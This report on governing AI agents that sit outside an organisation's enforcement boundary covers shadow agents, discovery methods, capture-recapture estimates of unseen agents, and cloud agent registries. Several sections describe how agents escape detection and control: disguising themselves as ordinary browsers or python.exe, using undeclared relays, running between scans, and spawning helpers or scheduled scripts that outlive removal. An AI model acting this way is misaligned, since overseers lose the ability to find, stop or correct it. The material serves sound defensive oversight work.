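# Governing AI agents that run outside a platform's enforcement boundary

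## What it means for an agent to be visible but not controllable

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as sending messages, running code or buying things, with limited supervision. While a person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, an agent's software turns the model's output into an action, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses a working definition of an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that converts the model's output into actions, and has tools that affect its surroundings (a command shell, a browser, the file system). Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet that definition.

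*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes most of the parties involved with an agent. The developer builds the system, by training the model or writing the software around it. The deployer runs the agent or serves it to users, and the user gives it instructions. A computing provider supplies the hardware. Services are the outside systems the agent acts on, such as an airline's booking site or a bank. Many firms that sell agents rent the model from someone else, so it helps to add the model provider, the company that runs the underlying model and answers the agent's requests to it.

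One party can hold several of these roles. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer using an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement, is deployer, user and computing provider at once. Microsoft became a deployer, but not the developer, of OpenAI's models when it put them into its own products.

More often, the roles are split among several parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that individual developers often control only some of the parts. Its example is HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for routine office work. HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the models, and the customer decides what the agent is for. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and the customer cannot inspect how the model behaves.

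### Visibility, control and the boundary between them

Chan and colleagues define visibility as information about "where, why, how, and by whom certain AI agents are used". They examine three ways to increase it: identifiers that mark an agent's actions as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and logs that investigators can read afterwards. All three are easiest where a deployer serves the agent to users, because all the agent's inputs and outputs already pass through the deployer's machines. A service that the agent uses has much less information. An airline, for example, can see a booking but not the instruction behind it or the other sites the agent visited first.

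Chan and colleagues write in their conclusion that visibility "is not by itself sufficient", because people whom an agent harms may understand its activities and still lack the power to intervene.

Control is the ability to refuse, limit, stop or undo an agent's actions whether or not its operator cooperates. That last condition separates control from influence. A company that can only ask an operator to switch off an agent has influence, which will often be enough, but the company can't stop the agent if the operator ignores the request.

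Controlling an agent requires an enforcement point, which is a place that an action must pass through, with no other route, and where someone can refuse it. Examples are a gateway, a login server or a bank's payment system. A filter on the office network is an enforcement point for a laptop that can reach the internet only through that network, but it can't stop the same laptop from using a phone's mobile connection. For the same reason, real-time monitoring is hard to classify as only a visibility measure. A deployer that monitors an agent can block a bad action because the action is still on the deployer's machines, while an auditor who reads the same record an hour later is too late to block it.

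A party's enforcement boundary contains the agents and actions that its enforcement points reach. Each party has its own boundary, so a purchase can be outside an employer's boundary but inside the bank's. A single agent can also be partly inside a boundary and partly outside it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that tools carry out many of an agent's actions and may operate outside the monitoring boundary of the system that called them.

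*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies a long-standing legal and economic framework for delegated action to AI agents. In the common law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of a principal and subject to the principal's control. Kolt treats monitoring and enforcement as separate remedies when that relationship goes wrong, and argues that both may fail with systems that act at superhuman speed and make decisions nobody can interpret. These are problems for a principal, who started with authority over the agent, whereas a company that finds someone else's agent in its systems never had that authority.

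### Five things that "governing an agent" can mean

When an organisation says it has its agents under management, it may mean that it knows they exist, knows who answers for them, can set their permissions, can stop them, or can undo what they did. In practice, some of these can be true without the others.

When a shop's website receives hundreds of page requests in a pattern no human shopper would produce, its staff can be fairly sure that an agent exists but may have no idea whose it is. Of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found only seven whose developers publish stable identifying strings and network addresses that a website can check. Six of the 30 look like people because they present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses.

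Even if the shop learns who is responsible for an agent, it may still be unable to control the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term identity binding for authenticating a person or company and linking an agent, or its actions, to that identity. It compares this to a car's licence plate. Police can use a plate to find out whom to fine, but not to slow the car down. Amazon was in roughly this position with Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Amazon knew whom to threaten with legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent, but knowing this did not let it change Comet's settings on a customer's computer.

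The difference between setting an agent's permissions and stopping it is easier to miss, because both controls may appear on the same administrator's screen. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks once, at start-up, and then stores. When an attacker compromises one of its components, the agent keeps using the stored approvals. If an administrator tightened the rules after start-up, they would also have no effect on the agent until something checked them. HubSpot Breeze lets customers restrict an agent's tools, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent in Breeze or in three other products (Alibaba MobileAgent, IBM watsonx and n8n). They relied on public documents and did not test the products, which may have undocumented stop controls. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw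 the whole deployment.

Even a working stop button may not halt all of an agent's work, because the agent can start other agents to handle parts of a task. In 2024, Chan, Ezell and colleagues noted that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had done this.

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Switching the agent off afterwards is easy but does not restore the logs. Whether an action can be reversed depends mostly on the service where it took effect. Chan and colleagues point out that banks can void fraudulent payments and social media companies can take down posts, but nobody can undo an injury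 caused by an agent operating a robot.

Some control is possible with very little visibility, so the five do not have to be achieved in order, either. A bank can reverse a payment without knowing that an agent made it. The six agencies recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from a trusted registry, which blocks agents because they are unidentified. This rule also blocks harmless agents, and it works only at access points the organisation owns.

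### Four places an agent can be

Imagine a retailer with a few thousand employees and an online shop.

The retailer's own technical staff build an agent to handle purchasing and run it on the company's platform, with accounts the company issued. Here the retailer can have all five abilities, at least in principle. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported by DIGIT, says an agent whose actions an organisation cannot "understand, monitor or contain" is not ready for deployment. The retailer can apply that rule because it decides whether to deploy the agent. It can still lose this advantage by managing permissions carelessly. In another of the six agencies' scenarios, an organisation has enforcement points but sets them to allow a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor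 tool inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

The marketing department subscribes to an agent that runs in another provider's cloud and reads the retailer's customer records over a connection. The retailer can close the connection, but without the provider's help it cannot stop the agent or delete what the agent has already copied to the provider's computers.

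An analyst installs an agent on a laptop using personal logins, pays for the model with a private account, and lets the agent use whatever work systems are already open in the browser. The analyst is then the deployer, and on the company's servers the agent's activity appears to be the analyst's. NCSC New Zealand's *Managing unsanctioned IT* advises restricting, or at least discouraging, the use of personal email accounts and other unmanaged credentials to log into work systems. What more the company can do depends on whose laptop it is. If it is a managed device, one whose settings and software the company controls remotely, the company may be able to remove the agent. If it is the analyst's own, the company can act only on its own servers. Chan, Wei and colleagues observe that no intermediary can monitor an agent that someone runs locally.

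Last, **an outsider's agent visits the website as a customer**. It logs in with the customer's password and puts shoes in a basket. The retailer has no contract with the agent's developer. Staufer and colleagues describe this as usual for browser agents, which operate in environments belonging to third parties who may have no relationship with the developer and no way to agree on terms or check them. The retailer can refuse the order, though it may not want to lose the sale. Refusing gives it real control over that one action, but the agent can then try another shop.

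### From shadow IT to shadow agents

The analyst's laptop is an example of an older problem, shadow IT. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) defines the term as hardware, software or services that people build, bring in or use for their jobs without the organisation's explicit approval, or even its knowledge. Employees turn to it when the official tools get in the way of their work, and sometimes just because their colleagues all use WhatsApp. The British NCSC's July 2023 guidance, also titled *Shadow IT*, likewise says that malice is rare and that the usual causes are things like too little storage or a slow process for requesting software. It distinguishes shadow IT from bring-your-own-device schemes, in which an employer with an effective policy keeps some control over company data on a private phone. With shadow IT, the organisation does not know whether the risk is nil or critical.

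Haag and Eckhardt describe overt shadow IT, which managers know about but largely ignore because the trouble of forcing everyone onto the official tool would outweigh the benefit. They also expected that blocking would push users into secrecy, and asked for research to test this. Both considerations have carried over to AI. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), an interview study of organisations that run critical infrastructure, one participant said of an unapproved tool: "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". In cases like this, the organisation chooses visibility without control, which may be sensible for a while. Plenty of organisations know about unapproved tools and still do not manage them. Knowing about them is still necessary, as the NCSC wrote in a September 2026 briefing on unapproved AI, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what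 you do not know'*: "You cannot manage what you do not know".

A shadow agent is an agent that people use for an organisation's work without the approval of those responsible for its systems. Unlike an unapproved file-sharing account, which holds whatever a person puts in it, a shadow agent acts with its user's privileges. It can install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services without anyone asking for each step, and an attacker who takes it over gets the same access. Canale and Soulis point out that the scripts and automations an agent leaves behind are also unapproved, and that some of them call a model and can create more.

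They put this into a small model. Let $X_t$ be the number of unapproved scripts, automations and similar artifacts in month $t$, and $A_t$ the number of employees using unapproved agents. Then

$$X_{t+1} = (1 - \delta + \sigma\phi)\,X_t + \rho A_t$$

where $\rho$ is the number of artifacts each of those employees' agents creates in a month, $\delta$ is the share of artifacts that disappear each month, $\phi$ is the share that can act as agents themselves, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which those produce new ones. If $\sigma\phi$ is smaller than $\delta$, the total levels off once adoption does. If it is larger, the total grows exponentially, however few employees there are. In their illustration, raising monthly removals from 5% to 15% brings a runaway case back under a ceiling, but the ceiling is ten artifacts per employee, ten times the level for ordinary shadow IT.

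Canale and Soulis say the numbers are invented to show the shape of the curves. They know of no measurement of $\sigma$, and the equation leaves out limits that a real company would run into, such as its computing budget or a shortage of useful tasks. The model is therefore weak evidence that any organisation faces explosive growth. It is more useful for showing where detection fits. Finding an artifact does not in itself change any quantity in the equation, but it makes deliberate removal possible, which raises $\delta$ if the person who found the artifact also has a way to remove it.

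## How organisations find agents nobody approved

Unapproved agents are hard to find because no tool detects agents directly. Each discovery method picks up one kind of trace, such as an installed program, a connection to a model provider or a granted permission. It misses agents that don't leave that kind of trace, however active they are.

### Where the traces are

The cheapest method is to ask. The retailer from the previous section could send every employee a form asking which agents they use, for what, and with which accounts. The answers record what an agent is for and who considers it theirs, which technical methods rarely reveal. They leave out agents that people would rather not mention. In a 2025 global study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used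 it. (Both figures cover AI in general, not just agents.)

A form also misses agents whose users don't think of them as agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that someone who switches on an automation feature in sales software may feel they have only made a shortcut. Even honest answers may not be comparable. In Baron's survey of 228 IT and security professionals, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 63% agreed that teams in their organisation describe agents inconsistently.

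On a managed device, the company can look for the software itself. A software inventory lists the products on each machine, using the operating system's records of installed programs and the files on disk. The list shows whether a coding assistant is installed, but not whether anyone uses it. A home-made agent of a few dozen lines has no installer, so it doesn't appear on the list. Microsoft's security software now also reports agents when it detects their processes running, but only for a list of named products. A home-made agent's process may appear only as python.exe, the program that runs any Python script.

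Canale and Soulis built an open-source Windows scanner, Agent Detector, partly to catch these home-made agents. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to identify an agent, because a developer's tool for installing packages also keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands. They call two programs "behavioural twins" if they behave identically and differ only in identity, such as a script that calls a model and a copy that calls a package index. A rule based only on behaviour cannot distinguish between them. Agent Detector therefore also checks where the connection goes, using a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It flags a process as a probable agent if the process connects to a model and has also started a command shell.

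They tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary workloads, and ran everything five times. Two behaviour-only rules flagged every twin as an agent. Agent Detector flagged none of the twins and detected each agent in most runs. The test is small, and the same people built the agents and the detector, so the results probably overstate how well it works.

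The detector found an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three. Hourly scans may be enough to catch such an agent, because if the scans were independent, the chance of missing it throughout an eight-hour day would be $(2/3)^8$, or about 4%. But a script that runs once for ten seconds has only about a 1 in 360 chance of coinciding with an hourly scan. The detector also missed agents inside a Linux system running within Windows, and agents that reached a model through an undeclared relay (a server that passes requests on under another name). It has to be on the machine it scans, so it can't check the analyst's own laptop.

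Network logs can also cover unmanaged devices, as long as those devices use the office network. A proxy, a server through which a company routes its web traffic, records which device contacted which service and when. Software then matches each service against a catalogue. Microsoft's software is designed to discover only the applications in its catalogue, which has more than 31,000. Even a correct match identifies only the service, not the program that contacted it. If the retailer's approved chatbot and an employee's unapproved script call the same model provider, their log entries look alike. An agent that runs an open-weight model on the laptop makes no outside connection to a model. A laptop at home bypasses the office proxy unless it has software that sends its traffic there.

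Encryption hides the contents of this traffic but not its volume or timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in both when they use tools. Canale and Soulis cite an F1 score of 0.866 for AgentPrint, a classifier that identifies which agent produced a stretch of traffic. The F1 score combines missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) cautions, based on earlier research into identifying websites from their traffic, that laboratory performance may not carry over to real networks. The same techniques can also reveal the topics people ask a model about, which the retailer does not need to know.

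An agent needs permission to reach company data, and granting it often leaves a record. When an employee clicks "allow" to connect an outside service to their work email, the login system stores the service's name, who connected it and what permissions it received. These records are probably the easiest way for the retailer to find the marketing department's cloud agent, which may never run on a laptop. An API key, which is in effect a password for programs, usually leaves a record of who created it and sometimes of when a program last used it.

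These records describe the credential but not the software that holds it. In Baron's survey, 43% said agents in their organisation used shared service accounts (accounts for programs that no single person owns), and 31% said agents operated under a human user's identity. The access records don't show a separate agent in either case. Only 32% could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. The analyst's agent works through sessions already open in the browser, so it needs no new permission and there is no grant to find.

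A company can also query its cloud accounts, but the results often don't show which items are agents. A cloud provider bills for what it runs, so it can list nearly everything in an account, including virtual machines, scheduled functions and service accounts. On that list, a program that calls a model every hour has the same kind of entry as one that resizes product photographs. Some providers, such as Amazon and Microsoft, also resell models, and use of those models is a better clue because it appears in the customer's account. The list omits agents in an account that someone opened with a personal credit card, or in a software vendor's cloud.

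To find agents that run in a vendor's cloud, the retailer can try the administrator's console. Business software with a built-in agent builder often has a page that lists the agents people have made in it, who made them and what data they can reach. This may be the most readable of the six records, but it covers only one product. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the agent-security company Zenity, found that 43% of organisations used four or more agent platforms and only 5% used a single one. Most administrators would therefore have several consoles to check. An outside agent that operates a product through an employee's login appears in that product's console only as the employee.

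### Estimating how many agents remain unseen

Organisations find more unapproved agents when they use several methods, and the overlap between the results gives a rough estimate of the total, including agents that no method found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a later catch has marks.

Suppose the retailer's device scan finds 60 agents, its access records show 40, and 24 appear in both. (These numbers are invented.) The retailer knows of 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 agents. The scan found 24 of the 40 agents in the access records, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the agents there are, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. This is the two-sample, or Lincoln–Petersen, estimate:

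$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{24} = 100$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two counts and $m$ is the overlap. On this estimate, 24 agents remain unseen, which happens to equal the overlap. With counts this small, the standard error from chance alone is about 10, so a true total of 80 or 120 would not be surprising.

The calculation assumes that an agent in the access records is no more likely than any other agent to turn up in the scan. This assumption is often false. A popular commercial product, with an installer and a standard request for permissions, is much easier for both methods to find than a home-made script that borrows its user's session. If there were 100 commercial agents and another 50 home-made scripts that neither method could detect, the counts would still be 60, 40 and 24, and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150.

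More generally, let $p$ be an agent's chance of appearing in the scan and $q$ its chance of appearing in the access records, with averages $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ across all $N$ agents. If detection by one method does not itself affect detection by the other, then for large numbers

$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{Cov}(p,q)/(\bar p\,\bar q)}$$

When the same agents are easy for both methods to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example with the 50 scripts, the fraction in the denominator is 0.5, so the estimate is 150 / 1.5 = 100.

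The estimate can also be too high. A scan of laptops and a query of cloud accounts cover different places, so they will have few agents in common even if each is thorough. Missed matches also inflate the estimate, for example when nobody recognises that a python.exe process on a laptop and an API key in the access records belong to the same agent. But where both methods rely on catalogues of known products, the estimate seems more likely to be too low, and the retailer should treat 100 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.

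### What the 2026 surveys measured

Most of the published figures on unapproved agents come from surveys that security and data-governance vendors paid for. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports on an online survey of 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, half of them more than once. Agent-related incidents were also common, with 65% reporting at least one. Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

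The 82% refers to enterprises that discovered an unknown agent at some point in the past year, which doesn't mean they have one now, as the headline of the Cloud Security Alliance's (2026) press release claims ("have unknown AI agents in their environments"). The category was also broad. According to *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article on Token's website (Simko, 2026), it covered any "AI agent or autonomous workflow" created without the knowledge of the security, IT or governance teams, so a single unannounced automation was enough for an enterprise to be counted.

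The alliance presents the 68% and the 82% as a mismatch between perception and reality. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least half of the respondents must belong to both groups. I don't think that shows those respondents were wrong. A company that searches regularly has some reason to trust its searches, and it will find unknown agents that a company that never looks would miss.

The 65% figure could include incidents involving approved agents as well as shadow agents. The number of shadow agents each company found, and how long they had been running, would be better evidence.

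Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 21% of organisations maintain a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), another 32% have records that are not real-time, 32% plan to build a registry within a year, 8% have none and 9% are unsure. The survey had 285 responses from September and October 2025, so it is more than a year old. Strata Identity, which sells identity-management software, funded it and co-wrote the questions. A live list that contains only approved agents would presumably count as a real-time registry, so the 21% is weak evidence of how many organisations know about their shadow agents.

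AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, commissioned Osterman Research to survey 750 people responsible for information management, data security or AI programmes. Osterman Research's summary, *The State of AI 2026* (2026), describes 21.1% of organisations as "unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity". The full report, AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), makes a narrower claim, that 21.1% of respondents don't know whether people are using unsanctioned tools to create agents for work. It also reports that 76.5% are very or extremely confident that they can detect shadow agents.

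Figures for security incidents vary widely between these surveys, which is a reason to be careful with all of them and not to give any single figure much weight. The share of organisations reporting at least one agent-related incident in the past year was 47% in the survey for Zenity, 65% in the one for Token and 88.4% in the one for AvePoint, all published between April and June 2026. Differences in sampling and wording probably account for much of the spread.

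Academic researchers have measured how widely people use agents, but not whether anyone approved them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and estimated that 15–19% of projects had them in mid-October 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), whose result Canale and Soulis cite, put the share at 22.2–28.7% of 128,018 projects. These counts can miss agents because developers can turn off an agent's signature or keep its configuration files elsewhere, and public projects do not show what companies do internally.

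Usage records avoid some of these problems because they are based on what people did rather than what their managers believed. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) describes an analysis by OpenAI and three universities of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Among active users of ChatGPT and Codex at outside organisations, the share using Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. OpenAI sells Codex, so this is not independent evidence.

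The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI goes undetected again comes from a vendor. Canale and Soulis cite a company that studied customers of its own discovery product and reported that their security programmes had detected roughly a third of the AI in use. That share may be higher at other organisations, because companies that buy discovery software may have more undetected AI than most. But any AI that the vendor's product also missed would make the true share lower.

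### How an inventory goes out of date

An inventory can go out of date within days even if nobody installs anything, because most agents let their user switch to another model provider by changing one setting. The agent's entry then lists the wrong provider, and customer data may be going to a company the retailer has never heard of, although EU data-protection law requires the retailer to know who processes that data. The catalogues used for the scans also go out of date. An earlier version of Agent Detector's catalogue lacked one of the two address ranges that Anthropic, a model developer, documents for its service.

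An employee's agents may keep running after the employee leaves. When the retailer disables a departing employee's account, an agent that depends on that account should lose access. But an agent with a service account or its own API key can keep working, because neither is automatically removed when the employee leaves. In the survey for Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 44% of organisations used or planned to use static API keys, which stay the same until someone changes them. The inventory may still list the former employee as the agent's owner.

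Many agents have no listed owner. In the survey for Zenity, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and the most common answer was between 26% and 50% of agents. The survey for Token found that 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired agents they no longer needed. When someone finds an agent without an owner, there may be nobody to ask whether switching it off would break something important.

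Inventories and access records can also miss agents that other agents start. If an approved agent splits a task among five helpers, they may share its credentials and finish within a minute, so both records show only one agent. Agents can leave behind scripts that a software inventory doesn't list. If a coding assistant has scheduled a script to run every night, the script keeps running after the retailer uninstalls the assistant.

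A periodic scan can connect the script to the assistant only if it runs while the evidence still exists. Continuously logging every program start and network connection would make that connection more reliably, and would also catch agents that run for a few seconds. Canale and Soulis discuss this option but did not test it. Logging produces far more data than an hourly scan. The retailer would also still need the scans, because the logs do not show what is installed or how it is configured.

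## What an agent registry records and what it can change

A registry is a record that someone maintains of the agents an organisation recognises, with an owner, a purpose and a status for each. It differs from an inventory, which lists whatever agents a search found. The large cloud companies now sell registries. Microsoft's, part of Agent 365, went on general sale in May 2026, and the one from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, followed in August.

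If the retailer registered its purchasing agent, the entry would probably list the agent's name, the team that owns it, a sentence about its purpose, the tools it can use, its endpoint (the network address where it accepts requests) and its status, such as draft, approved or retired. Microsoft's entries can also show the agent's publisher, its permissions and how much people use it, according to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026). How many of these fields are filled in depends on where the agent came from and how its developers built it.

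Entries that software creates contain less information. AWS can detect agents on AgentCore, its hosting service for agents, and write an entry for each. The entry has the agent's address and the account it runs in, but its name starts with "aws-autodetected-" and an account number. A person has to add any useful explanation of the agent's purpose. The record format in AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* doesn't show a separate field for an owner, so a customer who wants to record one would probably have to use the free-form metadata.

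Agent 365 has a rule that automatically assigns a new owner to agents without one. At first, the rule covers only agents made with Microsoft's Agent Builder. It fills the owner field, but the new owner may know nothing about the agent.

### Catalogues and admission gates

Most registries are catalogues, which describe agents so that people and other software can find them. A registry can also be an admission gate, which must approve an agent before it can run or obtain credentials. The two can look the same on an administrator's screen, but deleting an entry is a quick way to tell them apart. Deleting it from a catalogue only removes a search result, while deleting it from a gate stops the agent or makes its next request for credentials fail.

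AWS (2026) calls its registry a "catalog and discovery layer" and promotes it largely as a way for teams to find existing agents instead of rebuilding them. A catalogue can also help with security. In HKU SPACE's *Manage agents, tools and skills at scale with AWS Agent Registry*, a copy of AWS's launch post, the security company Check Point describes comparing what is declared in an agent's entry with what the agent does when it runs. But people who publish entries want others to find their agents, so an analyst running an unapproved agent on a laptop is unlikely to publish one.

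An agent must sometimes be registered to keep working. Microsoft's *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that an older registration interface would start to close on 15 June. Agents that used only the old interface would "stop functioning" unless their developers registered them again through the new one. The notice exempts agents built with Microsoft's own tools. It doesn't explain what would make the others stop, and it states that the new interface does not change agents' behaviour or their access to customer data. An agent on its developer's own server would presumably keep running and lose only what it gets from Microsoft.

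### Listing agents in another company's cloud

Agent 365 can also list agents on four platforms that Microsoft doesn't run: Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. Microsoft calls this registry sync. Suppose the retailer's marketing department has built an agent on Bedrock in the retailer's AWS account.

The administrator first creates a credential in AWS, then opens the registry in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, picks Bedrock and a region, and pastes in the credential. Microsoft's software checks that the credential works. When the administrator presses "Sync agents", the software uses it to retrieve the list of agents from Bedrock and copies their details into the registry. As of June 2026, Microsoft's documentation still described scheduled syncs as a future feature, so the registry's list may be only as recent as the last manual sync.

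What the registry can do next depends on the credential and on the functions the other platform offers to outside software. Microsoft asks for the following in its instructions.

| Platform | What the administrator supplies | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | An access key | Listing, reading, invoking and deleting agents, and invoking models |
| Google Vertex AI | A service account key | Listing, reading and deleting agents, or everything in the Vertex AI administrator role |
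| Salesforce Agentforce | An app's key and secret | Using the chatbot and platform interfaces and managing user data, at any time |
| Databricks Genie | A service account's ID and secret | Administering the workspace |

Neither the Bedrock list nor Google's narrower option includes a permission to stop an agent. In its May 2026 announcement, Microsoft said administrators would "soon" be able to start, stop and delete agents on AWS and Google Cloud from the registry. Pozin and Baroudi promised only actions that the other platform supports, "starting with agent deletion". Microsoft (2026) planned to make registry sync generally available in July, but it does not appear to have announced the start and stop functions since.

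Deleting an agent is a poor substitute for pausing it, because someone then has to rebuild it. If the marketing agent begins emailing customers the wrong prices, the retailer might want to pause it, check its settings and turn it back on the next day.

Sync also gives the retailer no new power over the agent. An administrator who can create that credential could almost certainly have deleted the agent in AWS's own console. Deleting agents from one screen is convenient, especially for a security team that doesn't know four different consoles, but the retailer can connect only accounts it already controls. If a software vendor runs the marketing agent in the vendor's AWS account, the retailer has no credential to paste in, and sync will not list the agent.

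Even in the retailer's own account, sync can miss agents. The Bedrock permissions in Microsoft's instructions cover agents built with Bedrock's own agent builder. Agents on AgentCore have a separate set of permissions, and Microsoft doesn't ask for any of them. AWS's automatic detection covers only AgentCore. Based on the documentation, the two registries could accurately list entirely different agents from the same AWS account.

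The registry holds powerful keys to other systems. With the Bedrock key, for example, someone could send instructions to any agent it covers, and the agent would carry them out with its own permissions. An attacker who stole the key could therefore get into a customer database that the key itself doesn't open, if one of those agents has access to it. Listing agents should need only the read permissions, so a retailer might try withholding the others, but Microsoft doesn't say whether sync would still work or why a registry needs to invoke agents.

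Microsoft offers more control over agents whose developers connect them to Agent 365 with its software development kit. Microsoft's guide treats this as a separate step from sync. Once developers have registered and connected an agent, administrators can apply policies to how it uses Microsoft 365 data and services. This suits the retailer's own developers, who can be told to install the kit. It does little about a developer who doesn't take part. (For agents on employees' laptops, Microsoft's controls work through the device instead.)

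### Who writes an entry, who checks it and what removal does

Other designs are open and don't belong to one cloud company. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to connect to tools. Its official registry lists MCP servers, the programs that offer those tools, rather than agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for communication between agents. Its agent card is a small file that describes an agent's skills, its endpoint and how to connect to it. The NANDA index, a design that began at MIT, is meant to work somewhat like the internet's domain name system. A caller looks up an agent's name and gets the location of a signed file of facts about that agent.

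| Registry or design | Who writes an entry | Who checks it | What removal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 registry sync | Microsoft's software, from the other platform's list | Microsoft checks the credential, not the agent | Deletes the agent itself, where the other platform allows this |
| AWS Agent Registry | The agent's developer, or AWS's detection software | A curator, unless the customer turns on automatic approval | Hides the entry, while the agent keeps running |
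| Google Agent Registry | Google's software for supported agents in one project, a person for the rest | Google's instructions include no separate review | Hides a manual entry; an automatic entry goes when someone deletes the agent |
| A2A agent card | The agent's developer | Nobody, unless a registry or caller does | Takes down the description |
| MCP registry | The tool server's developer | The registry checks that the developer controls the account or domain in the name | Delists the server, while installed copies keep working |
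| NANDA index | The agent's developer or host | Third parties can sign claims about the agent | Breaks the lookup, but not a connection to a known address |

A registry's checks can miss false claims about an agent. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, its registry checks an agent card against the A2A format. This will catch a missing field, but a card that falsely describes a refund agent as read-only would pass. A curator can investigate such claims and require a security review before approval, but customers who don't want to wait can set the registry to approve everything. A signature, as in NANDA, shows who made a claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim can still be false.

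Automatic detection avoids relying on developers to register their agents. AWS's launch post says it "avoids shadow agents", but this is true only of agents on AgentCore in accounts that belong to the organisation. An agent on an ordinary virtual machine does not appear in the registry. Google's automatic registration covers less of an organisation. Google Cloud's *Register agents* explains that it covers one project, so someone has to add agents from other projects, other clouds or the company's own machines by hand.

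Changes to an agent update its automatic registry entry, but changes to the entry do not affect the agent. Google Cloud's *Manage agents* tells administrators to delete the agent itself, after which its entry disappears. AWS works the same way and does not let an administrator delete an automatic entry while detection is on. The administrator can mark the entry as deprecated, which hides it from searches but also stops the registry from updating it. If the agent later changes how it communicates or authenticates its callers, the entry will be wrong, so deprecating an agent that people are worried about can leave the registry with less accurate information about it.

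Google's registry comes closest to an admission gate, because a separate product, Agent Gateway, uses it to control access. When an agent on Google's hosting service calls a tool or another agent, the gateway intercepts the call, looks up the destination in the registry and checks whether an access policy lets this agent reach it. If no policy does, the gateway blocks the call, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*. Removing a tool's entry can therefore cut it off from agents behind the gateway, but an administrator can still write a policy that allows an unregistered destination by its web address.

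The gateway uses the registry only for calls that agents make, not for requests they receive, so an agent without an entry can still run and take instructions. According to Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network*, the gateway also covers only agents "configured to use the gateway". Google supports this on two of its own services, with a limited preview for some machines elsewhere. Administrators can first run the policies in an audit mode, which logs the calls that the gateway would have refused but does not block them. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends checking this mode before enforcement starts.

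### Whether hiding an agent stops it

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, argue that a registry can do much of what a gate does. They built a trial system on AWS with six agents that answer human-resources and compliance questions. Each agent starts as a draft and can become approved, published, deprecated and finally retired, depending on its test scores. Other agents find it by searching the registry. Because these searches leave out draft and deprecated agents, Kang and Wang conclude that governance is "operationally enforced rather than advisory".

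Hiding an agent cuts it off from new callers if every caller finds its helpers by searching the registry, and nobody has to edit a dozen configuration files. But the trial is weak evidence that this works as enforcement, and parts of it suggest that it doesn't.

The rules require a correctness score of at least 0.90 before an agent can leave draft. One agent scored 0.80 in the first round, but Kang and Wang recorded it as passing. In their sample code, the command that approves an agent sends AWS a new status and a sentence giving the reason. The scores appear only as text in that sentence, so the rule is enforced only if the software or person sending the command applies it.

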